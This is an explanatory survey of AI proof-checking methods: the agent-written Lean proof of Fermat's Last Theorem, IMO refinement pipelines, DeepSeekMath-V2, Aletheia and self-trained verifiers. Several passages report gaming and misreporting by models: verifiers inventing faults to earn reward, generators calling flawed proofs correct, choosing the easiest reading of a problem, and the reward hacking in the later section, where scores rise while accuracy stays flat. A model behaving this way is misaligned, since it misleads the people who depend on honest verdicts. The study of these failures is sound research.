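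Splitting a proof into lemmas (smaller theorems along the way) can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and the model proves each one in half of its attempts. About one in 1,000 attempts at the whole proof then succeeds. If the checker accepts lemmas separately, the system needs only about 20 attempts at individual lemmas, because it never has to prove an accepted lemma again.

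### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest proof built this way is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote it in 11 days in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, but they occasionally suggested priorities.

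Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could take one open statement, prove it assuming the statements below it were true, and submit the proof to the checker.

Anthropic's timeline shows some of how the agents used the checker's feedback. On the ninth day, Lean rejected a file because of an "Ambiguous term". An agent worked out that two different things in Mathlib were called Gamma, and decided to write the full name. On the tenth day, the platform accepted a 7,300-line proof on the first try.

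These are anecdotes, and Anthropic doesn't report in its main account how many proofs Lean rejected, or whether agents usually repaired the rejected ones or started again. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 570 for each line of the finished proof, excluding generated boilerplate. A line of code is much shorter than that, so most of the text must have been reasoning, planning, reviews and discarded attempts, in unknown proportions.

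The account has more detail about errors that Lean couldn't catch. Trying to prove a false statement could waste days of work, so other agents usually reviewed statements first, and they found several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that it would hold in a certain case, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample.

Mistakes in intermediate statements could delay the project but couldn't make the final result wrong, because a false lemma can't be proved and a true but unhelpful one wouldn't complete the proof of the theorem that depends on it. Only the statement of the final theorem had to be correct, and a separate program confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

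The platform checked each theorem separately, so two theorems that relied on each other could both have been marked "proved". The team therefore planned to recompile the whole tree elsewhere, confirm that no theorem depended on itself, and list the axioms. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry".

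## Repairing written mathematics with a trained verifier

Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary language, which a checker such as Lean can't read. A proof also has no final number to compare with an answer key. A language model must therefore check the proof, in a loop of drafting, criticism and rewriting. Self-Refine used the same loop in 2023 and gained almost nothing on grade-school math problems. *Turing Agent* (November 2026) describes repeated generation, critique and revision as an increasingly common design for mathematical agents.

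### A pipeline for the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems that require full proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built their verification-and-refinement loop from prompts alone. They used a single model for every role, without web search or other tools.

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and asks for an honest partial result if the model can't find a full proof.
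2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. With a new prompt, the model acts as a grader, checks each step and writes a "bug report".
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the solution, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five, and gives up if serious faults persist.

The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the logic, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, since 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument. When the grader finds a gap, it assumes the step is true and checks the rest of the proof, so one report can list several faults.

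Step 2 also gives the model more reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Some of the pipeline's gain may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than from criticism.

If the grader has a random 30% chance of missing a flaw on each run, it will miss that flaw five times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But extra checks add little if they all miss the same flaws, as the judges in Iyengar's tests tended to do. Huang and Yang observed that the grader seldom missed critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. They didn't measure how often the grader missed critical errors or how often more runs caught them.

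With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems, all but Problem 6. That is 83%, though it is printed as 85.7% in the paper. For comparison, the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best itself. Human graders gave the chosen solutions 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5. This baseline is stronger than a single attempt, but it isn't matched to the pipeline's computation, because Huang and Yang ran their whole procedure several times per problem and don't state how many. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini hints to use induction and analytic geometry on two problems. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

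Better evidence comes from a 2025 mathematics competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code. In an independent test, MathArena ran their pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it at 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. The model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd, though the pipeline called the model many more times.

Such a budget can also be used to write proofs in parallel. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system called Nomos achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, a university competition, by scoring and consolidating parallel proofs, without any feedback-based revision.

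### Grading the grader

A prompted verifier has only the critical ability that the model already has. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained that ability directly. Experts graded model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|

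where s′ is its grade and s is the experts' grade.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the faults. Experts therefore graded some of the verifier's criticisms too, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. However, the verifier had been trained to raise that score.

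The generator had to write a proof and then grade it. Its reward, for correctly formatted answers, was

R = 0.76·R_Y + 0.24·R_Z

where R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_Z is the accuracy of the generator's own grade, by the formula above, times the meta-verifier's score for its self-criticism. If that last score is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
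|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and a higher reward still for fixing it. When Shao and colleagues simply prompted the generator to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

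As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading. They ran many analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier check the reported faults, and used the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported. A proof with no confirmed faults got the top grade of 1. This process replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof still enters the training data labeled as perfect.

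For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight criticisms and writes a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs. Checking each of these 64 times would take nearly 33,000 calls per round. The system stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks.

Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On China's 2024 olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on a fifth. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the generator usually identified real faults in its proofs. The checks therefore distinguished solved problems from unsolved ones well at this level. The search combined selection with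 repair, and Shao and colleagues did not test whether generating fresh proofs with the same amount of computation would have worked as well.

### Google DeepMind's research agent

Research problems are harder to check than olympiad problems because their proofs draw on a large literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Google's Gemini models. A flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026) shows three possible verdicts. If the verifier judges a solution correct, Aletheia outputs it. If the solution needs minor fixes, it goes to the reviser, and if it is critically flawed, the generator starts again.

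Feng and colleagues found that a model could recognise flaws it had missed when it saw the finished solution without the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. The second explanation fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply.

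On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which human graders scored at 96%. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of its answers were right. On both sets it beat Deep Think, Google's system for parallel reasoning, using the same underlying model and a similar or smaller amount of computation. This is unusually good evidence that a checking loop helps, because the comparison accounts for computation and people graded the answers.

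The team also tested Deep Think on 13 research problems, chosen because Aletheia had solved them. Deep Think solved only 8, despite using twice as much computation as Aletheia. This comparison is less fair because the selection favors Aletheia, which might also have missed some on a second run.

#### What the verifier let through

The 13 problems came from a list of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open, and its verifier passed answers to 212. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how mathematicians graded the 200 answers that were clear enough to judge:

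| | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the accepted answers were wrong, largely because the problems were so hard. Excluding the 12 unclear answers, Aletheia failed to give a correct proof for 625 problems, and it returned a flawed proof for 137 (22%) of them. As with weak generators and incomplete tests, the same error rate would make a much smaller share of accepted answers wrong if the model solved most problems. A verifier that works well on competition problems can therefore be unreliable on open ones.

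In the 50 misread problems, Feng and colleagues found that the model tended to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer. A proof checker would not have helped, since the proofs were valid. The longest step was the final investigation into whether the answers were already published and addressed the intended problem. It reduced the number of apparently new results from nine to five, and the team counted four in a later paper.

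A stronger version did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, ten unpublished research lemmas that mathematicians had released as a test. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), Feng, Jung and colleagues report two runs with different base models. Both runs answered the same six of the ten problems. A majority of the experts consulted judged four answers from the first run and five from the second to be correct. Each of the six problems had a correct answer from at least one run, but experts had to pick the better answer.

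On one of those six, only five of seven experts rated the answer correct. All seven agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether adding the missing details would count as a minor revision, so the standard a verifier should learn for written proofs is partly a matter of judgment.

Verifiers can also be too strict. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checking agent on Aletheia's valid proof of FirstProof's Problem 7. The agent failed to validate the proof in three runs, and it often stalled on conventions that mathematicians leave unstated. When the prompt supplied a missing assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent wrongly flagged one step but then dismissed its own objection.

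### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

A model can find a mistake more easily when it can compare the work with a correct solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (May 2026), Wu and Raghunathan used this to train a verifier without human graders. The teacher and the student are the same model. Both are prompted with the problem and an attempt, but only the teacher's prompt includes the reference solution.

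The student writes a verdict and a critique. At each point in that text, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. In symbols, training minimises

L(θ) = E[ D( V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*) ) ] + λ·L_RL(θ)

where x is the problem, y the attempt and y* the reference solution. V_θ is the student's distribution over possible verdicts and critiques, and V* is the teacher's. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and E averages over the generator's attempts. The last term, with weight λ, rewards verdicts that agree with the answer key. After training, the verifier works without a reference.

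Training the student only to imitate critiques written by the teacher brought no gain, so it matters that the student writes the text itself. Wu and Raghunathan think that, in use, the student drifted from the teacher's wording and reached points its training had never covered, a problem much like the distribution shift that SCoRe's developers found.

They tested the method with Qwen3-8B as the generator, on mathematics problems that the model usually fails. It had solved each "hard" problem in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts and the "hardest" ones in none. The loop ran for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if the verifier accepted the solution. They ran the same test on science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

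| | Mathematics, hard | Mathematics, hardest | Science, hard | Science, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 17.8 | 2.7 | 25.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 20.6 | – | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 27.4 | 5.5 | 42.4 | 21.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model with a trained verifier beat a model four times its size, but it may have used more computation. It could write up to 21 solutions, and writing all 21 would take about five times as much computation as one solution of the same length from the larger model, not counting the critiques. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters did nearly as well on hard mathematics, at 26.4%, so checking can take less computation than solving.

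Wu and Raghunathan also trained a verifier with a meta-verifier's scores, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, and saw little effect. They had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so their experiment isn't a direct test of the earlier method.

#### What the critique adds

A trained verifier can help by giving better verdicts or by writing better critiques. To isolate the effect of the critiques, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones from the answer key. In the baseline, the generator saw only a message that its solution appeared to be incorrect. On the hard problems, adding critiques from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points, and critiques from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

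In one example, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The generator used the plain average of the starting numbers as the limit and answered 1,010. The untrained verifier accepted this answer. The trained verifier correctly rejected it on the grounds that repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The limit is 1,347 because later starting numbers enter more of the averages. The trained verifier's critiques aren't always sound. On a problem about a slow watch, it marked an elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect and then calculated 140 hours itself.

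Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with fresh attempts, using the same verifier and the same number of solutions. Revision did better for the original Qwen3-8B but worse for a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers alone, with no training in using feedback. The comparison doesn't count the extra text the generator processes when it revises.

#### Training the generator inside the loop

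The researchers then trained the generator to use the verifier's feedback, keeping the verifier fixed. They started with the version that ordinary training had stopped improving, let it solve problems over several rounds with the verifier's critiques, and rewarded it if the final answer was right.

The generator's accuracy on first attempts, before any feedback, also rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. More steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. After 20 rounds with the trained verifier, accuracy on the hardest problems was 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the generator that had continued ordinary training.

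Most of the first-attempt gain didn't depend on the trained verifier. Over both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with critiques from the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator criticised itself during training. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy reached 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism. Practice at revising seems to make a model better at solving problems, even when it writes its own critiques.

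### When scores rise and accuracy doesn't

With the untrained verifier, the solutions' scores kept rising over the rounds while their accuracy stayed flat. Wu and Raghunathan treat this as reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without achieving the real goal. Here it happened because the generator revised its text in response to criticism, without any change to its weights.

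The number of accepted solutions can rise even if the revisions fix nothing. Suppose 100 solutions are all wrong and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong solutions each round. If accepted solutions leave the loop, 20 will have passed after one round and about 67 after five, all still wrong. Revision can make matters worse, because a critique shows the generator what to change to avoid the same objection. The generator might add a confident justification for a false step. Too much search against a scorer did similar damage in the 2021 experiments, but there the solutions didn't change in response to the scores.

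Training the verifier greatly reduced the problem. When the loop accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of the accepted solutions were correct as without training. The proportion of accepted solutions that were correct also rose as the loop accepted more.

Wu and Raghunathan could detect the failure only because they had an answer key. On an open problem, the verifier's score may be the only evidence available, and it could rise whether the proof was improving or merely becoming more convincing. Passing many checks by the same model doesn't show that the proof is correct either, because the loop has selected for whatever that model accepts. In the Erdős study, mathematicians found that most of the accepted answers were wrong, but it took them weeks.

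The risk grows when later work builds on accepted claims. *Turing Agent* describes two research agents, Danus and Ansatz, that store intermediate results after a language model has reviewed them. A false result that passes review could support many later arguments. This could not happen in the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One solution is to translate the finished work into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates.

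It isn't clear how far self-trained verification would help with proofs. The experiments used problems with known final answers and graded only those answers, so they don't show how often the verifier accepts a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Training also needs reference solutions, which open problems lack. A verifier for such problems would have to apply what it learned from solved ones.

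### Checking from both ends

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) changes what the verifier does instead of training it. The system checks each solution in two directions. The backward check tests the final answer against the conditions of the problem. The forward check goes through the key claims in order, looks for the first that fails, and tests whether the solution answers the whole question.

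Substituting answers back into the problem and checking that none are missing catch different errors. Squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x = 2 and x = −1, but substituting −1 into the original equation shows that it isn't a solution. If the task is to find every number whose square is 9, the answer 3 passes substitution, and only a completeness check shows that −3 is missing.

The system accepts a solution only if the same version passes both checks, so any revision cancels earlier passes. If the fault is in the check rather than the solution, the system rewrites the check. Algebra software and a logic solver do the exact calculations.

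Zou and colleagues tested seven model configurations on 170 competition problems with final answers. Average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.7%, compared with 52.2% for Self-Refine, 54.4% for the backward check alone and 61.4% for the forward check alone. The repair rate was 40.3% and the damage rate 4.1%. The break-even rule from the first section implies that correction at those rates would help any model with initial accuracy below about 91%. The one configuration that started close to that threshold, at 88.8%, did not improve.

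Much of these gains may come from extra computation. All the revision methods had the same limit on rounds, but BiVerify makes more calls and uses more tools within a round than simple self-criticism. The only sampling baseline was a vote over three solutions. For one DeepSeek model, switching on extended reasoning raised first-answer accuracy from 44.1% to 88.8%, while BiVerify without extended reasoning reached 71.2%. For GPT-5.4 mini, BiVerify did better, reaching 70.6% compared with 50.6% for low-effort reasoning.
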